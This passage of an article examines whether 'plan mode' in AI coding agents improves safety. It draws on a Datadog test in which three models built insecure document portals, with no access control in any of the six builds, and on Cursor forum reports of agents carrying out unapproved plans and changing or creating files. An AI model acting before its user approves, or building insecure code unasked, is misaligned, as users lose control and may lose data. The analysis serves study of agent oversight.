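People who defend planning often value it for reasons other than catching faults. One Cocoa user said a structured plan made them think more carefully about what they were looking for. A Magentic-UI participant said planning with the agent was their favourite part of the interface from a safety point of view. The person behind a security test at the software company Datadog likes plan mode because it suggests options they didn't know about and makes it easy to change direction. A plan can have these benefits even if its reader would miss a serious mistake in it.

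### Six versions of one app

That test, Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), compared plan mode with each agent's default mode. The tester asked Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5 to build a small "document portal" where users could log in, upload and search for documents, and comment on them. Each model received the same prompt and built the app once in each mode. In plan mode, the tester always chose the recommended or top option.

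In all six versions, any logged-in user could open, download or comment on anyone else's documents. Datadog treats this as a critical flaw. But the prompt never said that documents should be private, and a team might want a portal where everyone can read everything, so the agent needed to ask who should be able to see each document. In plan mode, the models asked about things like the web framework and where to host the app, but not about who should have access to documents.

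The other problems varied:

| Model | Default mode | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Password-reset links didn't work | More security measures, but document downloads didn't work |
| Composer 2.5 | Users could disguise the type of file they uploaded | A built-in secret key could let an attacker pose as an administrator |
| GPT-5.5 | The app could reveal password-reset codes | It no longer revealed the codes, but it didn't limit repeated login attempts |

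Datadog found "no meaningful correlation" between plan mode and more secure code. Each model ran only once in each mode, so the test could have detected only a very large effect. Composer's dangerous secret key, for example, might not have appeared if the tester had run the same prompt again. Sonnet 5 also reviewed all six versions of the code, including the two it had written.

The test shows that an agent can go through a planning stage without raising an important question, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens. Even if each model in plan mode had a 50% chance of asking who could see the documents, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three would ask.

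The test also can't show how much a careful user would gain from plan mode. The tester always took the recommended or top option, which gave the agents almost no information about what the app was for. A user who wanted private documents might have noticed that the plan didn't mention them. The test better reflects the experience of someone who approves whatever the agent suggests, and it gives no reason to expect that plan mode would make that person's software more secure.

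### When the agent didn't wait

Reviewing a plan doesn't help if the agent starts before the review is finished. A user on Cursor's forum reports returning to their desk to find that Cursor had begun carrying out an unfinished plan and had created about 50 files. The thread, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, concerns a version from November 2025.

The user also reported deleted files and lost data, but the detailed analysis in the post, which the user had Cursor write, mentions only new files and other unspecified changes. It suggests that the planning tool may have approved the plan automatically, but a model's explanation of a fault in its own software is weak evidence. Cursor replied that its team already knew about plans starting without confirmation and was working on the problem.

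In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"*, a second user describes a misunderstanding with a version from March 2026. The agent had suggested a heading for the plan, and the user replied, "let's use it". The agent took this as permission to carry out the whole plan and began changing files. The reply was ambiguous, and the user thought the agent should have asked what they meant.

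Cursor's staff asked about the user's settings and couldn't reproduce the fault. After the user reported that it had happened again, the staff said an update had addressed it. These individual reports don't show how common the problem was, because people rarely post on a forum to say that an agent waited as it should.
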